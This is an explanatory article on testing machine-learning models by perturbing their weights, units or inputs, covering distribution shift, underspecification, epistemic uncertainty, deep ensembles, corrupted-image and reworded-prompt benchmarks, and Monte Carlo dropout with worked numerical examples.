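# Testing a model's robustness by perturbing its weights, structure or inputs

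## Distribution shift, epistemic uncertainty and the reason for perturbing a model

A perturbation test slightly changes a trained machine-learning model or its input and measures the effect on the output. The tester may add random noise to the model's weights, switch off some of its parts, refit one part, or alter the input. Engineers use these tests to look for weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, especially failures on data unlike the training data, and to estimate how much to trust a single prediction. The method applies to image classifiers, language models and robot controllers because all are now usually neural networks.

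### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) writes layer ℓ as g_ℓ(h) = W_ℓ h + b_ℓ, where h is the list from the previous layer, W_ℓ is a table of weights, and b_ℓ is a list of constants called biases. A fixed nonlinear function then acts on the result; a common choice turns every negative number into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The last layer produces the prediction, for instance a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the predictions match the known answers reasonably well. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

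Suppose a unit in such a layer has inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The sum is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is negative, so the unit outputs 0. If the first weight is raised from 2 to 2.6, the sum becomes 0.1, and the unit outputs 0.1. The next layer now receives a different number for the same input, but its weights have not been adjusted for the change. Such a change in the signals reaching a layer is called an activation shift.

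### Distribution shift

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which they set aside before training. Because these data come from the same source as the training data, the score estimates how well the model will do on more data from that source, called in-distribution (ID) data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can occur when a hospital buys a new camera, or when a robot moves to a room with a different floor. Data from the changed source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The held-out score doesn't measure accuracy on OOD data, and it is informative about that accuracy only to the extent that the two sources are similar.

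Accuracy can fall sharply even when a person would hardly call the task different. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.1% of the held-out photographs correctly, but only 55.8% of heavily corrupted versions of them. The average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy also grew, from about 3 percentage points to about 32. So neither its accuracy on the original test photographs nor its confidence in each answer was an adequate guide to its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

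### Underspecification

Some failures under distribution shift have familiar causes, such as badly chosen training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) identified underspecification as another cause in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models may behave quite differently on data from other sources, and the usual procedure doesn't identify which ones will behave well.

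The paper illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate the difference between the two rates, but not each rate separately. If the difference is 0.2 per day, a transmission rate of 0.5 with a recovery rate of 0.3 fits the counts, and so does 0.3 with 0.1. In the standard textbook model, the faster recovery leads to a peak with about 9% of the population infected at once, and the slower recovery to a peak of about 30%.

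*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with fifty copies of the neural network ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and ought not to matter. In the paper's 2020 preprint, all fifty scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of 75.9% on the standard test, but their scores varied more on corrupted photographs. The 2021 version puts the variation on some of these tests at orders of magnitude more than on the standard one. A good result under one kind of corruption also did not reliably predict a good result under another. Much larger models, first trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when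 only the seed of the final training stage changed.

The phrase "orders of magnitude" could mislead, because the baseline is a variation of only about a tenth of a percentage point. Corruption also lowers the accuracy of all fifty models, and differences between seeds cannot explain the loss they share. Disagreement on individual images is perhaps more informative. According to the preprint, two of the models gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test images, although their scores were nearly identical. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, they differed on 51%.

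The researchers found comparable effects in medical models. The seed changed how well a classifier for diabetic eye disease worked with a type of camera absent from its training data, by more than one would expect from the standard test. It also changed a skin-condition classifier's accuracy for patients with particular skin types, while overall accuracy stayed stable. In language tasks, it affected how heavily a model relied on correlations between gender and occupation.

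If the data cannot distinguish these models, choosing one of them is arbitrary, and its answer on an unfamiliar input depends partly on the seed. Comparing several models at least shows which inputs the choice matters for. The comparison doesn't require labels, so a tester can count how often two models differ on the new camera's images without knowing the correct answers.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

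A model's prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the training data leave open which model is right (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits receives a smudged figure that people label 4 about as often as 9. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more examples of the same kind would not reduce it. If the classifier instead receives a letter from an alphabet absent from the training set, the uncertainty is epistemic, and further data could reduce it.

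*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) points out that the two call for different remedies. High epistemic uncertainty suggests collecting more training data of the kind in question. High aleatoric uncertainty suggests recording something new about each case, since more of the same data would not reduce it. The paper adds that the line between the two is often unclear in practice. For example, some uncertainty that seems irreducible might be reduced if a better scanner showed whether the smudge was a 4.

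A widely used way to separate them relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes/no question to which a model gives probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Now take several models θ that fit the data, give each the input x, and average their predicted probabilities for the answer Y. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defines total uncertainty as the entropy of that average, and epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the prediction and the model parameters. Rearranged, the definition reads

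H[Y | x] = E_θ[ H[Y | x, θ] ] + I[Y; θ | x].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which is usually taken as the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if one learned which model was right.

| Probability of "yes" from the two models | Total (bits) | Average entropy of the models (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
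|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the average alone cannot distinguish the three cases. In the top row both models predict 0.5, so learning which model is right would not change the prediction. In the bottom row one model predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, so all the uncertainty is about which model is right.

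Strictly, the formula requires a posterior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible setting of the weights given the training data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. In practice, people train or construct a handful of models and average over them, so the result depends on how they produced those models.

Jain and Bates also work out what the quantity looks like when the training set is large. For a yes/no question the mutual information is then approximately

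variance of the predicted probability ÷ [2p(1 − p)],

measured in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The variance shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, which fits the idea of uncertainty that more data can remove. The denominator means that the same spread of predictions counts for more when the true answer is nearly certain. The derivation assumes that some setting of the model is exactly correct and that enough data would single it out. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks.

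### Deep ensembles and what they cost

The standard way to get several models is to train each one separately. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training the same architecture on the whole training set several times, five by default, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. They also tried an older technique, giving each member a random resample of the data, but this made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks generally do better with more.

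Averaging the networks' predictions also improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. The main test of uncertainty was to show letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the letters rose as networks were added, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less compute and switches off random units of one network. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so an ensemble can agree even on an input from outside the training data.

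Jain and Bates studied the disagreement in deep ensembles by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of the same data. This let them separate disagreement that comes from the data sample from disagreement that comes from the random seed. Across four tasks, covering natural photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the data part was between about a fifth and a little over half the size of the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble, in which the data never vary, gave estimates between 83% and 94% of the size of the seed part. Jain and Bates take the larger size of the seed part as an explanation of why deep ensembles work. Because the seed part is larger, the usual measurement of "ignorance" also mostly reflects how much training results vary from run to run.

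A five-member ensemble requires five training runs and storage for five sets of weights, and Zamyatin and colleagues note that the expense grows in proportion to the number of members. This is inconvenient for a small image classifier but usually prohibitive for a large language model, where a single training run may be the main expense of a project.

### Measuring whether a score works

Comparing a substitute that takes less compute with the method it replaces requires a way to grade uncertainty scores. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the positives are three OOD images with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the negatives are two ID images with scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The OOD image has the higher score in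 five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of an epistemic estimate can change for reasons unrelated to the input. Kirsch trained ensembles of small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. When he made the networks 128 times wider, the average mutual information on the clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110, while accuracy on digits stayed between about 98% and 99%. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85. A high AUROC therefore shows that a score ranks the tested inputs well, but it does not provide a threshold that would carry over to another model.

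### Perturbing one model instead

Perturbing a trained model can produce an ensemble without extra training runs. One adds random noise with standard deviation σ, called the perturbation strength, to the trained weights, and each new draw of noise gives another model. The ensemble can take little storage if the noise is low-rank, meaning confined to a few directions. Running it still requires roughly one pass through the network per member, as Quint acknowledges of her own method, which builds an ensemble from a single trained network.

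Ensemble members that need few extra resources do not necessarily differ much from one another. Zamyatin and colleagues examined BatchEnsemble, in which all members share one table of weights and each has its own learned rank-1 adjustment, the simplest pattern of changes a table can have. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the OOD set. The deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.924, a single model 0.893 and BatchEnsemble 0.888. On a scale where identical members score zero, disagreement on the house numbers was 0.277 for the deep ensemble and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with wider networks and longer training, so the finding may not hold at larger scale. The deep ensemble's advantage over a single model was also modest, and their error ranges over five repetitions overlapped slightly.

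Comparing models made sense because they fit the training data equally well, but a network with random noise added may not fit it as well. The noise has to be large enough that the models are not near-copies, yet small enough that their disagreement does not come from damage to the models.

### A change in the data, a change in the model, and doubt about the model

People discussing perturbation can easily confuse a distribution shift, an activation shift caused by altering the weights, and epistemic uncertainty. In a distribution shift, the inputs change but the weights don't. A new camera, for example, produces different images, which lead to different activations. With weight noise, the image stays the same, and the activations differ because the tester has altered an earlier layer, as in the unit whose output went from 0 to 0.1. Both give the next layer unfamiliar numbers, so one looks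 like a possible substitute for the other. But the noise is random and the tester chooses its size, σ, whereas a new camera changes images in particular ways that don't depend on σ.

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about which model is right, and it can be present without any shift. D'Amour and colleagues' networks, for example, disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images. When the data do shift, models can agree despite this uncertainty, as with the letter "I".

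Most perturbation tests depend on at least one of two inferences. The first is that a perturbation can stand in for a real shift in the data, so whether a model's output stays stable under noise of a given strength predicts whether the model will work under changed conditions. The second is that disagreement among perturbed versions of a model measures epistemic uncertainty, so a wide spread of answers to an input indicates that the training data did not determine what the model should do with it.

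## Corrupted images, reworded prompts and other altered inputs

The oldest perturbation tests alter a model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. The tester strengthens the alteration in steps and records the model's accuracy, and sometimes its confidence, at each step. Real shifts also reach a model through its input, so these tests can be a more direct substitute for them than weight noise, provided the alterations are similar enough to the inputs the model will receive in use.

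### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the standard version of this test, a benchmark called ImageNet-C. They used software to alter the ImageNet test photographs with simulated camera noise, blur, snow, fog, heavy compression and similar damage, each at five levels of severity. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, count 16 kinds of corruption, which makes 80 altered versions of the test set. Each altered photograph keeps its original label.

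The benchmark's summary score is the mean corruption error. For one kind of corruption c it compares the model's error rates E at the five severities with the error rates A of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

Suppose a model misclassifies 20%, 25%, 35%, 50% and 70% of the images as the fog thickens, and AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The sums are 200 and 400, so the model's score for fog is 200/400, or 0.5. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all kinds of corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps a corruption that is hard for every network from dominating the average. But the score doesn't isolate robustness, because a network that makes fewer errors on clean photographs usually makes fewer on corrupted ones.

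In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared methods of estimating uncertainty on images corrupted to different degrees. They trained networks on clean images and measured accuracy and calibration at each severity. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make it well calibrated on held-out data. Calibration generally got worse with severity for all the methods. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but fell behind other methods on badly corrupted ones, as one might expect, since its constant was fitted to data like the training set. Deep ensembles performed best in most comparisons, and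 a handful of networks per ensemble gave most of the benefit.

Later results were less favourable to ensembles. Lu and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 and compared ensembles of up to 30 of them with single ResNets of up to 200 layers. As total model size grew, mean corruption error fell faster for the single networks than for the ensembles. Adding members also raised the ensembles' calibration error on ImageNet-C. This doesn't quite contradict the 2019 study, which measured how much an ensemble improves on one of its members, whereas Lu and colleagues compared ensembles with other uses of the same number of weights. They were also promoting a rival method, the epinet, a small network attached to a frozen larger one, although its corruption error was no better than that of the larger network alone. Both studies found that temperature-scaling constants tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs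 mostly brought no gain on the altered sets, and in a few cases did considerable harm.

### Altered text

The nearest equivalent of image noise for a language model is corrupting a growing fraction of the text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this to 300 passages with six kinds of change, including typing errors, synonyms, shuffled order and random replacement of tokens (the word pieces a model reads). They measured how much the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, differed from its output on the clean text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability.

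The two measures didn't always agree. Replacing 30% of the tokens changed the output about as much as replacing 30% of the words (0.58 and 0.57), but the negative log-likelihood was 8.6 for tokens and 7.4 for words. When Chan and colleagues raised the rate of random character substitution from 30% to 50%, the output changed more, but the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.2 to 6.7, which on its own would suggest a milder corruption.

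These passages have no right answer to get wrong. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions that do have one, taken from widely used tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They group their alterations by the part of the prompt affected:

- Word-level changes include typos, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
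- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, with GPT-4o doing the rewording.

The table gives results for five of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each entry is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging alteration in the group.

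| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. Their table supports this for word-level changes, where Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost about as much accuracy as open models. But padding lowered the two commercial models' accuracy by less than 2 points and the smallest Llama's by more than 21. The paper's headline claim that accuracy falls by as much as 21% comes from that Llama result, so it describes one small model under the worst kind of padding. The paper also states that GPT-5 shows the largest absolute declines, but three open models in its table lost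 more on average.

The typos are also much more frequent than most people's, with each word having a 50% chance of receiving one by default. GPT-5 ran with its internal reasoning set to the minimum, and it might have done better with more. In a separate test, having Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning only slightly reduced its average loss from word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to their successors.

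Small drops in performance can still change how models rank against each other. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most, while splitting words left it mostly intact. Combining two alterations was usually worse than either alone, and some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's performance on MMLU by around 45%.

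### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because of how someone typed it. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues record whether the model answers each question correctly under each alteration, writing Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. They then split the variance of Y:

Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ],

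where D stands for the question and P for the alteration. The first term on the right is how much the success rate differs from question to question, which they attribute to difficulty. The second is how much the result for one question varies with its wording, averaged over questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

A model might answer three questions, each worded four ways, and get the first right in all four wordings, the second in two and the third in none. Its success rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the variance between questions is about 0.167. The variances within questions are 0, 0.25 and 0, which average about 0.083. The total variance is 0.25, so a third of the variability comes from wording.

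By this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variability in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. If a model is nearly always right, a large share can reflect only a few changed answers, because the total variability is small. The experiment also ran each prompt only once, so some changed answers may come from the randomness with which a model generates text. Romanou and colleagues therefore call the wording term an upper bound.

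Guessing also raises the score. If a model picks at random among four options each time, its expected success rate is 25% on every question, so practically all the variability appears as brittleness. Romanou and colleagues use saturation to explain the finding that wording accounts for more than half of the variability on MMLU and GPQA. They argue that many models now know enough to answer these questions, so the remaining differences are in robustness. That seems plausible for MMLU, but guessing could be a large part of the explanation for the smaller open models on GPQA, whose questions are meant to be hard for experts.

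### Validity gates and severity levels

If a perturbation changes the right answer, the original answer can no longer be used to score the model. Suppose a problem asks how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 12, and a program that adds typos changes the 12 to 13. A model that answers 39 is correct, but a scorer who still expects 36 will count an error. A validity gate is a check that removes such cases before the test. ImageNet-C has no such check for individual pictures, and at the highest severity of corruption some of them may need a different label, or none.

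Romanou and colleagues later had GPT-5 judge a sample of 2,400 of their questions with the riskiest word-level changes, and it found five in which the change had destroyed necessary information. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures came from small edits in critical places, such as breaking up the phrase "greater than" or dropping an "of" between two quantities.

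Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, checks each altered problem before including it in the test. She has a language model generate variants of 100 school mathematics problems in seven families. Six should leave the answer unchanged: paraphrase, noisy spelling, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to point this out. Automatic checks confirm that the numbers are intact, and for most of the families a language model also judges whether the meaning is preserved. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed.

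Severity runs from level 1 to level 5. For five of the families it depends on the share of the text that has changed,

1 − 2M ÷ T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. If both versions have 100 characters and 80 match, the score is 1 − 160/200 = 0.2. Golsefid assigns the level from this measurement. If she requests a level-3 paraphrase and the result measures as level 2, it enters the test as level 2. A model's collapse point in a family is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the unaltered problems.

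The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not collapse at any level of paraphrasing, noisy spelling, formatting changes, irrelevant sentences or extra background. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 with irrelevant sentences and at level 3 with extra background. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, collapsed at level 2 with noisy spelling. All four models collapsed when given conflicting instructions, though the two stronger ones did so only at level 5.

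Averaged over all families, accuracy declines gently up to level 4 and then drops steeply at level 5, where even o4-mini gets only 65%. This drop comes mainly from a change in the type of question, so it is not evidence of a breaking point. In the unanswerable family, the levels stand for different kinds of problem, and level 5 problems have an impossible premise. The three commercial models usually did the arithmetic anyway, flagging the impossibility only 7–8% of the time. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, flagged it 47% of the time.

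The number of changed characters is also only a rough guide to how much a change should matter. The broken "greater than", for example, altered very little text. Chan and colleagues used a model's own gradients to pick the most harmful replacement tokens, and compared them with random replacements at the same positions. With the same number of edits, the chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models they tested. Golsefid acknowledges that nobody has compared her automatic judges with human ones. The gates may also be biased towards milder alterations, if a heavily altered problem is more likely to fail a check even when its answer is unchanged.

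### Whether uncertainty rises with severity

If disagreement among models measures ignorance, it ought to grow as the inputs become stranger. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, found that it did for tables of data such as patient records and chemical analyses of wine. Their classifiers choose which columns to look at, much as a doctor chooses which tests to order. The researchers added random noise to half the columns of the test data. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between each classifier and auxiliary models trained with other random seeds or resampled data. These are the averages when the classifiers could see up to 70% of the columns:

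| Noise σ | Decision tree: accuracy | Decision tree: epistemic uncertainty | Neural network: accuracy | Neural network: epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 0.045 | 78% | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.047 | 78% | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 0.051 | 76% | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.059 | 70% | 0.020 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 0.068 | 60% | 0.038 |

Uncertainty rises with each increase in noise in both models, except that with only 30% of the columns available, the network's uncertainty stayed at 0.004 under the mildest noise before rising. As in Kirsch's experiment, uncertainty values can't be compared between models. Under the heaviest noise, the network gets 40% of cases wrong, yet its uncertainty is still lower than the tree's on clean data.

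A rising average also doesn't guarantee that the score is higher for wrong answers. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues tested this separately by discarding the most uncertain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Accuracy improved most when they ranked predictions by total entropy, and noticeably less when they used the epistemic part alone.

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, found a type of shift for which a model's uncertainty changed in the wrong direction. Their models classify items in a graph, which is a set of items joined by links, such as Amazon products that customers often buy together. They sorted the items by a structural property, trained the model on part of one half and tested it on items from the other half, without altering any inputs. One such property is density,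 the share of possible links between an item's neighbours that actually exist. Four neighbours have six possible links among them, so if three exist, the item's density is 0.5. In this case, the model was trained on items with dense neighbourhoods and tested on items with sparse ones.

The uncertainty score was the entropy of a single network's prediction. Its average AUROC (out of 100) was 81 when the unfamiliar items were the less popular ones, 86 when they were far away in the graph, and 52 when they were chosen by density. It was 44 and 41 on two Amazon datasets and 37.5 and 36 on two other graphs, so on these four the network tended to be less uncertain about the unfamiliar items than about the familiar ones.

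Bazhenov and colleagues point out that standard graph networks can't count triangles, which density depends on. This explains a score near 50 better than one near 36. Perhaps many items in the sparse half have a large number of neighbours, which give the network more information. Low uncertainty isn't always a mistake. On the graph with a score of 36, accuracy hardly changed between the two halves, so there was little reason for uncertainty to rise. On the Amazon dataset with a score of 44, however, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.7%, and the score didn't reflect the drop.

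Deep ensembles raised the two Amazon scores to about 51, which is still no better than guessing. The result also depends on how one divides the data. When a smaller share of the items counted as unfamiliar, the average for density rose to 63.

Lu and colleagues saw a similar reversal with photographs. On ImageNet-O, a set of pictures of things outside the thousand ImageNet categories, both single ResNets and ensembles were on average more confident than on ordinary test images. These pictures were deliberately chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with confidence. The result therefore shows that such pictures exist and that ensembles of the same network don't fix the overconfidence, but not how common such pictures are.

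### Artificial and natural shifts

The main objection to tests with artificial alterations is that success on them may not carry over to natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Their natural shifts included newly collected photographs and video frames. Because models that do better on the standard test also tend to do better on shifted data, they measured what they call effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data beyond what standard accuracy would predict. If models with 75% accuracy on the standard test typically get 63% on the new photographs, a model that gets 75% and 65% has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

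They found that robustness to artificial corruption carried over little, if at all, to the natural shifts. Many training methods that helped with noise or blur gave no effective robustness on new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes improved effective robustness, though the gains were mostly small.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed part of this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that training on artificially altered images did help with some real shifts, including naturally blurry photographs, but not with others, such as a change in the country where the photographs were taken. Together, the two papers suggest that an artificial test is informative about natural shifts that resemble it and much less so about others. This fits D'Amour and colleagues' observation that doing well under one corruption doesn't reliably predict doing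 well under another.

The point about training data has held up better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP lost far less accuracy on the natural shifts than ImageNet-trained models with the same score on the standard test.

Bazhenov and colleagues avoid part of the objection because every item in their tests is real. But they still choose the dividing line themselves, and they say they would prefer natural shifts where data on them exist. Neither Romanou and colleagues nor Golsefid tested whether the language models that best handle generated typos and paraphrases also best handle the prompts that hurried or inexperienced users actually write.

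## Monte Carlo dropout and the search for a disagreeing model

A tester can also switch off parts of the network. The usual tool is dropout, which began as a training aid. At each training step, dropout sets the outputs of some randomly chosen units to zero, so the remaining units have to produce the answer. This discourages units from depending too closely on one another and reduces overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training data. After training, engineers normally turn dropout off and scale the weights down to compensate for the extra active units.

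Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, has four steps:

1. Train the network with dropout as usual.
2. Give it the input with a fresh random selection of units switched off, and record the output.
3. Repeat this T times with the same input.
4. Use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

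For a numerical prediction, the total variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + variance of the T outputs,

where 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. If four passes give 3.1, 2.9, 3.4 and 2.6, the prediction is 3.0 and the variance of the outputs is 0.085. With a noise variance of 0.04, the total is 0.125. For a classifier, one can treat each pass as a separate model and split the entropy as for an ensemble.

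The method requires no extra training, which probably explains much of its popularity. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and extended the predictions far beyond the data. An ordinary dropout network confidently predicted an absurd value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd, but the outputs varied widely between passes. In another test, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1 over twelve images. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the rest 7. For the two images labelled 5, the scores for different digits overlapped heavily across 100 passes, so the label was unreliable.

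### The Bayesian argument

To interpret the spread as epistemic uncertainty, we need a reason to treat the thinned networks as models that the data don't rule out. Gal and Ghahramani found such a reason in variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior distribution. We choose a family of simpler distributions and look for the member q closest to the posterior.

In their family, each column of a weight table randomly either keeps its fitted values or becomes all zeros. A column holds the weights applied to one unit's output, so setting it to zero has the same effect as switching off the unit. Drawing a model from q is therefore the same as applying dropout. They showed that finding the best q leads, after some approximations, to the ordinary training objective for a dropout network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training a network this way therefore fits q,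 and each random pass uses a draw from an approximate posterior.

But the closest member of a family can still be far from the posterior. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, checked this on a regression problem with ten weights, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of such a model. None of them was the true model, so q assigned the true model a probability of zero. An ensemble of five separately trained networks would usually fail the same test, so this failure is less serious than it sounds. Their more serious criticism is that q usually has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, because dropout sets each weight to either zero or its fitted value, regardless of which other values the data allow.

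### A spread that need not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the dropout spread need not, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a corrected version of the argument. The simplest case is a model with one weight w that predicts w times its input. Every training example has input 1 and output 2. Dropout keeps the weight with probability 0.5, without rescaling, so the average squared error is

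0.5(w − 2)² + 0.5(0 − 2)².

The second term doesn't depend on w, so the best fit is w = 2. The prediction is then 2 when the weight is on and 0 when it is off, which gives a variance of 1. This calculation doesn't involve the number of examples, so the variance is the same after ten examples as after ten million. If a Bayesian instead estimates w from n measurements with a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/n, which falls from 0.1 after ten measurements to one ten-millionth after ten million.

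The average prediction is also wrong, at 1 instead of 2. Most software rescales, which here doubles the contribution of the weight whenever the weight is on. The fitted weight is then 1, but the predictions are still 0 and 2.

Osband and colleagues give a formula for a model with d such units, whose contributions add up. Without weight decay and with a keep probability of 0.5, it gives these results:

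| Units | Average prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.04 |

Adding units reduces the spread, while adding examples with the same average output has no effect. A wide network could therefore look confident after very few examples.

They also prove more generally that, for any network with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every training example leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. They admit that this is somewhat contrived, and real datasets grow by adding new examples, not copies. In Gal and Ghahramani's formulation, weight decay gets weaker as the dataset grows, so copying would have some effect. In the one-weight model, though, it wouldn't reduce the spread of predictions, because a weaker penalty lets the weight grow, and the spread grows with it.

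The consequences are easiest to see when a program uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often. A common strategy, Thompson sampling, is to draw one model at random from the posterior and play the machine that this model predicts will pay more often. As the posterior narrows, the program should choose the worse machine less and less often. With dropout at a fixed rate, there is always some chance that all the units supporting the better machine are off, so the program's rate of mistakes never falls to zero.

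### Tuning the dropout rate

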